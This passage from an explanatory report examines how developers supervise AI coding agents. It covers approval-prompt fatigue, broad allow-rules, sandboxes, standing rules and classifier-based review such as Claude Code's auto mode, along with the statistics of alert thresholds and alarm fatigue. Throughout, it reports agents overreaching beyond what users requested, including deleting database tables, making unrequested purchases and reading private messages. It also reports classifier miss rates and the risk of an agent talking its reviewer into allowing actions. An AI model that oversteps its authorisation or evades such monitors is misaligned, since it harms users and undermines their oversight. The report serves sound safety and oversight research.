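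Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17 to 5 percent compares different people rather than tracking the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the command at random or how many testers were in each group. If it didn't randomise the position, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Habituation would produce a drop like this, but tiredness or differences between testers could also explain it.

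Even if habituation caused the whole drop, it would not explain most of the failures, because about 83 percent of testers who were shown the command early approved it. Some may already have had a habit of approving prompts in their ordinary work. Others may have trusted the test environment, or read the command without recognising the danger. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Anthropic doesn't report how long the testers looked at the prompt or what they understood.

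The published results also leave out how often the testers refused harmless commands. A person who refused 14 percent of all prompts at random would catch about 14 percent of the dangerous ones. The 3 percent refusal rate among Claude Code users suggests that the testers did better than random refusal, but those users were different people doing different work.

There is similar evidence from outside Anthropic. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. In most cases where the agent overreached, a person had explicitly approved the action. It seems safe to conclude that people often approve harmful actions when prompts are frequent, but 13.6 percent is not a reliable estimate of the share a developer would stop at work.

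### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Reading a prompt helps only if the prompt contains what the developer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. The researchers looked for causes in the model, the software around it and the user's review.

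User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, users had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the prompt did not contain enough information for the user to make an informed decision. Some cases involved both.

In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched for the result. The user had to decode the whole line to learn that it would change only one word. The prompt also offered to stop asking about that kind of edit. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in `setup.py` to run.

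In the migration, the immediate effect of the delete command is clear, but the prompt doesn't show who uses the table. A developer who has learned that prompts omit important facts has less reason to read the next one, even when fully alert.

The 290 reports are evidence of how review fails, but they can't show how often it fails, because people publish accounts of lost files and not of the thousands of prompts they answered without trouble. Another limitation is that an AI agent initially labeled most of the reports, although the researchers reviewed its labels by hand.

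### Turning the prompts off

Many developers turn off some or all prompts. In Claude Code, an allow-rule lets commands that match a pattern run without approval, and a bypass mode skips the prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

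Most of these rules were very broad. According to Anthropic, 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through a program such as Python. The second kind is almost as permissive, because a Python program can also delete files or database tables. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. At some point, 62 percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but some of them may have silenced only one prompt.

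A developer who writes such a rule has made one decision about many future commands, which is different from failing to read each prompt. That may be sensible if the agent works on a disposable copy of the data. Zhong and colleagues concluded that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. Anthropic's usage figures fit that conclusion, but they don't record anyone's reasons. They also make the 97 percent approval rate harder to interpret, since a developer who has bypassed the prompts no longer answers any and isn't counted.

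### What practitioners say about their own decisions

Salerno and colleagues asked people for their reasons, interviewing 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveying 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could select several answers, and 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent that they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

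Some of the interviews describe something close to habituation. One participant worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another simply found careful reading exhausting. A third objected that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster, and a fourth often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. Three participants deliberately paid less attention when the agent ran in a controlled environment that limited the damage it could do.

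Practitioners also said that they read selectively. About 77 percent of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. If the developer in the migration does this too, they are more likely to notice the deletion than the approval rates suggest. But 70 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic's testers performed. The two groups are different, and the survey relied on volunteers' own accounts, so some of the gap may come from people overestimating how careful they are.

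Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure, so a tool that learns from past approvals should not treat it as proof that the user wants the same decision made automatically. A tool that learned from the migration's first 60 approvals might be learning from approvals of prompts that nobody had read.

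## What can replace a prompt for every action?

A developer who doesn't want to answer a prompt for every action has other ways to control an agent. They can approve a plan, restrict what the agent can reach, write rules in advance, let a second model review the actions, or use software that adjusts how often it asks for approval. Each option moves the decision to a different time, which changes how much the developer knows about what the agent will do.

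| Approach | What the supervisor decides | When | The deletion in the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Whether the proposed approach is right | Before the work starts | Never appears in the plan |
| Restricted environment | What the agent can reach | At setup, then whenever the agent needs more | Runs if the agent has full access to the database |
| Standing rules | Which kinds of action to allow, refuse or ask about | Before the work starts | Stops only if a rule covers it |
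| Automated review | What to do about blocked actions | Occasionally, during the work | Probably stops |
| Adjusted autonomy | Many cases at first, fewer later | During the work | Depends partly on earlier approvals |

### Approving a plan

When Claude Code presents a plan, the developer can accept it and let auto mode review the work, accept it but approve each edit by hand, send it back with comments, or rewrite it in a text editor. Some agents ask for a second approval at the end. Devin, one of the products classified in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), stops once for its plan and again for its pull request, the finished changes it proposes to add to the shared code.

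Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single permission prompts. The number of decisions in a plan could explain the whole gap, even if users read plans no more carefully than prompts. If users object to 3 percent of decisions, whether in a plan or a prompt, and each plan contains 16 independent decisions, they will object to at least one decision in 39 percent of plans.

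Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command. In Claude Code, a developer rejects a plan by choosing to keep planning, and may do so to add a detail to a plan they mostly like. Someone who sends a plan back twice before accepting it adds two rejections and one approval to the count. A 39 percent rejection rate is about 64 rejections for every 100 accepted plans, and a minority of developers who revise repeatedly could account for many of those.

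There are still good reasons to expect people to read plans more closely than single prompts. A plan usually arrives soon after the developer has written the instruction, and many developers who see one have chosen plan mode because they want to review it. To separate the effect of closer reading from the effect of a plan's size, researchers could put the same mistake in a plan and in a single prompt, then compare how often people catch it. Anthropic's figures come from ordinary use, not from such a test. They show that people use plans to correct an agent's direction, but not how many bad plans people would notice.

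### Restricting what the agent can reach

In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a program can read, change or contact. OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox by default, with no network access and, typically, with access limited to the current workspace. Codex works without prompts inside those limits and asks the developer only when it needs to go beyond them.

Willison wrote in March 2026 that he trusts a sandbox far more than a model's judgement, because a sandbox applies the same restrictions every time. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and a task that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

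The migration is one such task because the agent has to reach the shared database. Once the developer opens that connection, the sandbox cannot distinguish a command that lists tables from one that deletes them. A database account without permission to delete tables would block the deletion, but the developer would have to set up that account beforehand.

### Writing rules in advance

Developers can set a standing rule that makes the software allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of actions. In Claude Code, a rule that refuses an action applies in every mode, even the one that skips prompts. Developers can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and auto mode will block actions that would break it. But Anthropic warns that a limit stated this way can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, and recommends a standing rule for any limit that must hold.

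Rules help only if people are willing to decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, which involved email, travel and personal data. The user's requests required 11 of them. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those requests, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

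One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the 10 actions that a model had flagged, including all seven overreach actions. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model flags some actions | Standing rules |
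|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its 14.5-point gap from the second group was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

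The rules had little effect because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing the user had requested, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They didn't know which actions the agent would attempt, so it was reasonable to keep the decision open.

Choosing "ask" explains why the rules didn't help, but not why this group did worse than people with no rules. If they had refused overreach at the prompts as often as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61 percent of it in total, slightly more than the first group. Instead they approved two-thirds of the prompts for overreach. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

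Yan could not identify the reason. People who have asked to be consulted may feel that the safeguard has already worked when the question appears, but the experiment didn't test this. Some approvals may also have been sensible. In the first group, for example, 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. But everyone faced the same seven actions, so the choice of actions can't explain the difference between groups.

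Yan later added participants to the rules group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Among the first 94 participants, whom the software had assigned at random, the gap between the rules group and the first group was 25 points, but only 16 of the 94 had standing rules.

### Why Yan's participants refused more than Anthropic's testers

People asked to approve every action in Yan's experiment blocked about 60 percent of the overreach, while Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands planted in their coding sessions. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, and some testers saw more than 50. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. But the number of prompts alone can't explain most of the gap, because the testers refused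 only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The tasks differed in more important ways. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, so a participant saw something worth questioning every two or three prompts. Each tester saw one planted command among many ordinary ones, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Yan's prompts also described in plain language what the assistant would spend or whom it would contact, whereas the testers had to interpret commands.

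Yan's participants had also just answered eight questions about what they would want an assistant to do. They spent about eight seconds on each action and had no task other than supervising, while the testers had coding work to do. These differences probably favoured Yan's participants, but nobody has tested their effects separately.

The two experiments also got different results for automated review, because they measured it differently. Anthropic counted the commands its reviewer would block, and the reviewer caught far more than the testers did. Yan's model could only let an action through or ask the participant, and participants approved 46 percent of the overreach it flagged, so those who had the model's help did no better than those without it. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions, but also three of the 11 actions the user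 needed.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode usually blocks a suspicious action first and involves the developer later, if at all. It checks each tool call in a fixed order:

1. The developer's own rules settle the calls they match. Auto mode sets aside very broad permissions, such as a rule that lets any Python program run.
2. Reading files and editing those in the working directory mostly go ahead without review. The developer can inspect the edits afterwards.
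3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the reviewing model, called a classifier.

The classifier compares the call with what the developer asked for. According to Anthropic, it receives the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. In the migration, that input wouldn't show that the finance team's program reads the table, but the classifier's default rules should still block the deletion. Telling the agent to tidy up the database would not count as permission, because the developer would have to name the deletion and the table.

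When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. The developer gets a notification and can approve a retry from a list of recently blocked actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on. If the agent is running unattended, it skips the blocked action and keeps working.

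This fallback is useful when an agent is stuck, or when the classifier keeps blocking ordinary work because it lacks context about a company's systems. It doesn't help when the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous action, because without a block the developer gets no prompt.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The customers in the article still make some decisions themselves. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto verifies each tool call when the agent works on production infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health stops auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so their practices may not be typical.

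### What the flagged sessions show

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database.

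Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Anthropic found a lower rate with auto mode at every level of severity it tested.

These figures don't come from a randomised test. Auto mode was not yet the default, so developers may have chosen different modes for different work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, where serious harm is easiest to cause. If developers followed that advice, manual sessions would look worse even if both kinds of review worked equally well. Manual sessions could also look better than they should if cautious developers preferred manual approval.

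Another problem is that the rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags. Suppose each mode produces 63 seriously harmful sessions and the system flags all of them. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates are 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged or how many took place in each mode. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, though it gives no sign that auto mode makes serious harm more common.

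### The defaults in the main coding tools

The main tools no longer ask about every command by default, but they differ in what they ask about. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a mode called Auto-review. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls on the user's list of allowed commands run immediately. Other calls run in a sandbox if possible, and the rest go to a classifier. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to the documentation, shows Auto-review as the default in June 2026 and notes that Cursor calls the lists and classifier best-effort guardrails.

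| Tool | Default | When the developer gets a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode, in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions | After repeated blocks, or where a rule requires one |
| Cursor | Auto-review | After some of the classifier's blocks |
| Codex | A sandbox without network access | When the agent asks to go beyond the sandbox |

Cursor reports that its classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 percent of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. In Codex, according to documentation from May 2026, the user reviews requests to leave the sandbox unless they assign this to a separate reviewing agent. OpenAI uses that agent in its own work.

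The settings also depend on how people run the tool. In current versions of Claude Code, non-interactive runs start in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode, and the software denies any call that needs approval but doesn't have it.

### Permissions that change during the work

Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions they could barely see or control (cited in Salerno et al.). Two research prototypes, ConLeash and Hedwig, instead use the developer's answers to decide what to ask about next.

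*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, designed for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them to outside services. Its prompts let users choose how much to allow. If an agent wants to search a file for prices, the user can allow searches in that file or in the whole sales folder. Later searches within that limit go ahead, but a search elsewhere brings another prompt. Users can also write limits in ordinary language, such as never sending a tax form to anyone.

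Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary interface that offered "allow", "deny" or "always allow" for a whole tool. They granted lasting permissions in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with the ordinary interface. Those permissions let 41.9 percent of tool calls proceed without another prompt. ConLeash also enforced 45 of the 48 limits that participants wrote, and failed on the other three, which were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

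Yan's participants rarely committed to a fixed rule, whereas ConLeash users often did. One likely reason is that ConLeash users choose a rule while looking at a concrete request, and the rule offered covers little more than that request. But the two studies used different people and tasks. Li and colleagues also tested their own system on a small group. Their main results concern what people chose and liked, so they don't show that participants stopped more harmful actions.

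*Hedwig* goes further and learns when to ask. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs getting through review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code.

Hedwig scores each proposed action on features such as the size of the change, how much it could affect, whether it touches security and how the developer answered similar requests. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, and those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but appeared in a summary for later review. Only actions scoring below 0.20 needed the developer's approval first. Repeated approvals raise the score of similar actions, and refusals lower it. The developer can withdraw trust from one part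 of the project without resetting it elsewhere, and strict rules apply regardless of the score.

No developers have tested Hedwig in a formal study. Shukla and colleagues invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, trained Hedwig on made-up decisions for each, and ran two small programming tasks. They used another model to label which of the 11 changes each developer would want to review. For the cautious developer, Hedwig checked in about all four changes labeled for review and two others. Claude Code, working from written instructions, checked in about two of the four. For the permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig checked in four times and Claude Code never did.

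Each made-up decision reflected a consistent preference, so the evaluation doesn't show what Hedwig would learn from prompts that a developer approved without reading. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help it give less weight to careless approvals. It doesn't yet take into account whether an action can be undone, which matters more when an agent deletes a table than when it edits a script. The two tasks were routine code changes, and Shukla and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to data migrations.

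## How accurate must an alert be before people heed it?

Any program that reviews an agent's actions needs a threshold, a level of suspicion above which it raises an alert. Dangerous commands run unnoticed if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, most alerts are false and the developer may start to ignore them. The best threshold depends partly on how many dangerous commands it misses and how many false alerts it raises, and partly on how people react to alerts that are often wrong.

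### Choosing a threshold

Signal detection theory applies to a program that checks tool calls just as it does to a person on watch. Suppose the program scores each call for how suspicious it looks. Dangerous calls mostly score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The program flags calls that score above a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more dangerous calls but also flags more harmless ones. Higher sensitivity (d′), which means the two groups' scores overlap less, can reduce both missed dangerous calls and false alarms.

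The best threshold is the one with the lowest average cost. If *p* is the base rate, the cost of mistakes per call is:

*p* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

To find the threshold, consider one call with a particular score. The expected cost of letting it through is the probability that it is dangerous times the cost of a miss. The expected cost of flagging it is the probability that it is harmless times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is the better choice when the first cost is higher. By Bayes' rule, that happens when:

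likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given score is among dangerous calls than among harmless ones. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous, a false alarm takes a minute to deal with and a miss takes two hours to repair. An alert is then worthwhile when the ratio is above 999 × 1/120, or about 8.3. A call at this threshold has less than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, but it is still worth a minute's check because the repair would take 120 times as long.

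The threshold should therefore be lower when the possible damage is greater, as it is for the finance team's records compared with a disposable copy of the data. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) likewise recommends that a classifier used for security deny high-risk permissions and allow low-risk ones. It compared two classifiers that decided which permissions a task needed. One withheld a necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks. The other did so in 11 percent, but left more risk from unnecessary permissions.

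### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

The share of alerts that are real also follows from Bayes' rule:

share real = (*p* × hit rate) / (*p* × hit rate + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate)

Anthropic has published the error rates needed for this calculation. Its auto mode classifier works in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model evaluates the call again, reasoning before it decides. The first filter alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5 percent and a miss rate of 6.6 percent. With both stages, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4 percent and the miss rate rose to 17 percent.

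The table applies these rates to 10,000 tool calls, 10 of them dangerous. That base rate is an assumption, because Anthropic hasn't published one.

| | First filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | About 9 | About 8 |
| False alerts | About 849 | About 40 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.1% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alerts, but five in six of the remaining alerts are still false. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08 percent, a fifth of the published rate. With both stages, 68 percent of alerts would be real if one call in 100 were dangerous, and 2 percent would be real if one call in 10,000 were dangerous.

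Adding the second stage separates dangerous calls from safe ones better than raising the first filter's threshold would. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, d′, which measures this separation, is about 2.9 for the first filter and 3.6 for the two stages together. The two stages miss 17 percent of dangerous calls with 0.4 percent false alarms. The first filter would have missed about 41 percent if its threshold had been raised enough to match that false alarm rate.

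Used alone, the first filter would miss about one fewer dangerous call per 10,000 calls but raise about 809 more false alerts. If each alert takes a minute to check, that is worthwhile only when a missed call does more harm than losing about 13 hours of work. Auto mode changes this calculation because a false alert usually goes to the agent, which tries another approach, rather than to the developer.

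### How reliable the published rates are

Anthropic measured the false alarm rates on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, but it estimated the miss rates from only 52 dangerous actions. A 17 percent miss rate means nine missed actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

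In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a pull request without authorising it to overwrite the code's history.

Later tests produced lower miss rates on other sets of actions. Anthropic reports that its classifier missed 12 percent of synthetic attacks before changes suggested by Apollo Research, a testing company, and 7 percent afterwards. It didn't publish a new false alarm rate. A classifier can miss fewer attacks by flagging more actions, so the improvement could come from a lower threshold, better sensitivity or both. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, which might have improved its sensitivity.

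Anthropic also says that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, the payroll company, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10 percent chance of at least one.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. According to BestHub's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode blocked 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (19 percent) and 22 of 111 that didn't (20 percent), so on these tasks a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. The result was similar for the actions that reached the classifier. The tasks were unusually hard, and ordinary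 requests are often clearer, but the 17 percent miss rate evidently doesn't hold for every kind of work.

### When a detailed account makes reviewers too suspicious

A model reviewer's threshold can also shift for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem.

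Chen and colleagues presented an assistant's recommendations with no account of how it had reached them, a short account, or a detailed one. The most elaborate account included a claim that the assistant had double-checked one requirement. That claim was false when the recommendation violated the requirement. The researchers call these accounts traces, but unlike a coding agent's trace, these were written claims about the work rather than a record of it.

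The reviewers caught more than 99 percent of the bad recommendations whatever the account, but they rejected more of the good ones when the account was detailed. Across the five models, false alarms rose from 39 percent with no account to 60 percent with a detailed one. Sensitivity stayed about the same, at a d′ of 2.4 and 2.7, so the reviewers' threshold for rejecting a recommendation had dropped. The effect varied widely. In the worst model, false alarms rose from 58 percent with no account to 96 percent with the most elaborate one, while two Claude models showed no clear change.

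In about 60 percent of the wrong rejections, the model's stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labeling the reviews by restaurant eliminated this objection and cut the worst model's false-alarm rate from 96 to 65 percent. Even with labels, three of the five models rejected more good recommendations as the account grew more detailed.

Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That assumes half of all work is flawed. If one item in 1,000 were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to be about 15,000 times as bad.

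Auto mode's classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so it avoids this problem. Anthropic removed them for the opposite reason, to stop the agent from talking the classifier into allowing something. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages, and that version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. The results from Chen and colleagues also cover only errors that a reviewer could see, unlike the error in the migration.

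### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

The cost formula leaves out how false alarms affect a person's response to later alerts. Meyer, who studied warning systems, distinguished *compliance*, which is acting on an alert, from *reliance*, which is carrying on with other work when there is no alert. In principle, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Wickens and Colcombe write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that experiments by Dixon and Wickens and by Maltz and Shinar tend to support this.

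The two effects partly overlap. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, while misses weakened only reliance.

Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments in which student pilots kept a cursor on a target while watching a display for aircraft that would come too close. In both, an automatic alert classified about 75 percent of the aircraft correctly. In the first, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In the second, a lower alert threshold produced 4 misses and 16 false alarms. With the lower threshold, pilots complied less with the alerts, but they tracked the target better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that extra false alarms can be worth accepting because misses were harmful.

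That conclusion may not extend to coding agents. More than half the aircraft were on a conflict course, so 42 of the 58 alerts (72 percent) were real even with the lower threshold. In the 10,000-call example, only 17 percent of alerts are real with both stages, and 1 percent with the first filter alone.

People's reliance on alerts seems to rise gradually with the alerts' accuracy. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that the larger the share of real alerts, the more often people acted on them without checking. People also trusted the absence of an alert more when it was more often correct. When the automation performed worse, they were more likely to check its advice against other information. A developer who gets many false alerts might therefore check each one before acting rather than ignore them all, if checking is quick enough.

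Learning how far to rely on the absence of an alert is harder. With both stages of Anthropic's classifier, about two of the 10 dangerous calls raise no alert, but 99.98 percent of the calls without an alert are still safe. If the classifier broke and never raised an alert, that figure would be 99.9 percent. A developer could work for months without noticing the difference, so quiet sessions are poor evidence that the classifier works. Planting known dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with its testers, is a much faster way to check.

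### Are aids below 70 percent reliability worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies that compared people's performance with and without an imperfect aid. They fitted a line relating each aid's reliability to the benefit it gave. The benefit disappeared at a reliability of about 70 percent, and below that level people did worse on average than without the aid.

Wickens and Colcombe explain that people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better alone, which is how a bad aid can do harm. They put the accuracy below which people do better alone at about 75 percent, which suggests that 70 percent is not an exact limit.

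A larger problem is that these studies usually define reliability as the share of all judgements that are correct, which is nearly useless when problems are rare. In the 10,000-call example, the classifier's two stages together are right about 99.6 percent of the time, but a program that never raises an alert would be right more often. If the cockpit alert from the second experiment kept its hit and false alarm rates but only one aircraft in 1,000 were on a conflict course, about 0.2 percent of its alerts would be real.

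Whether an aid helps also depends on how well people do alone. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 percent of planted commands, so even a mediocre aid could improve on that if they heeded it. The 70 percent figure is a reasonable summary of the laboratory tasks that Wickens and Dixon reviewed, but it can't serve as a minimum standard for alerts about coding agents. A developer needs two more useful measures, the share of alerts that are real and the share of real problems that trigger no alert.

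### "Cry wolf" in the laboratory and outside it

People respond less to alarms after false ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect (Breznitz, 1983). Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms that were real 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time while they did another task. About nine in ten participants responded roughly as often as the alarms were real. If developers did the same when 17 percent of alerts were real and they couldn't tell which, they would respond to one or two of the eight real alerts in the 10,000-call example.

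Evidence from real workplaces is less consistent. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts about possible collisions at US air traffic control centres, 45 percent of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored real ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

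Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of tornado warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. They adjusted for other differences between places and storms, but they didn't observe how individuals responded to the warnings.

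The difference may be because controllers can see the traffic and judge an alert within seconds, whereas a household can't easily check a tornado forecast. If so, false alerts should do less harm when the developer can check them quickly. An alert about a command that overwrites a local file might be easy to check, but one about the deletion in the migration would be harder because the evidence is in another team's project.

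### Alarms in hospitals

Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond more slowly to alarms, or stop responding, after many that needed no action. A patient's death brought the problem to public attention in the United States in 2010. Monitors had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

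*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a count of every alarm from patient monitors in five intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day.

Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8 percent were false. One patient with a weak heart signal produced 45 percent of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the others were too. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies in which 86 to 99.5 percent of alarms were false.

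Many correct alarms needed no response either. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 502 were real. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and an implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who ignored every alarm would have been right more than 99 percent of the time, but could have let six patients die without help.

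Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them, so their results show conditions in which alarm fatigue is likely, but not how often it delayed or prevented a response.

Hospitals can remove many of these alarms, but this helps only if the important ones remain and people respond to them. At Boston Medical Center, Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the default settings on one cardiac unit so that alarms sounded for conditions that needed a response. Audible alarms fell by 89 percent, though this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. Other hospitals have added short delays so that an alarm doesn't sound if the problem quickly goes away. *Staggering Number of Hospital Monitors Leads to Alarm Fatigue* (2014), an article about the San Francisco study, says that delays reduced alarms but that researchers hadn't measured their effect on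 patients.

### What industrial plants require of an alarm

The power and chemical industries had similar problems and wrote guidance on alarms. Two widely used documents are EEMUA 191, from a British-based association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both limit alarms to conditions that require the operator to act. The system should record other events without raising an alarm.

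EEMUA 191 also gives benchmarks for the average number of alarms that one operator receives in normal operation:

| Average rate | Assessment |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| One every 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| One every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |

ISA-18.2 has similar limits. About six alarms an hour is acceptable, and 12 is the most an operator can manage. A nurse responsible for two of the beds in San Francisco would have heard about 16 an hour.

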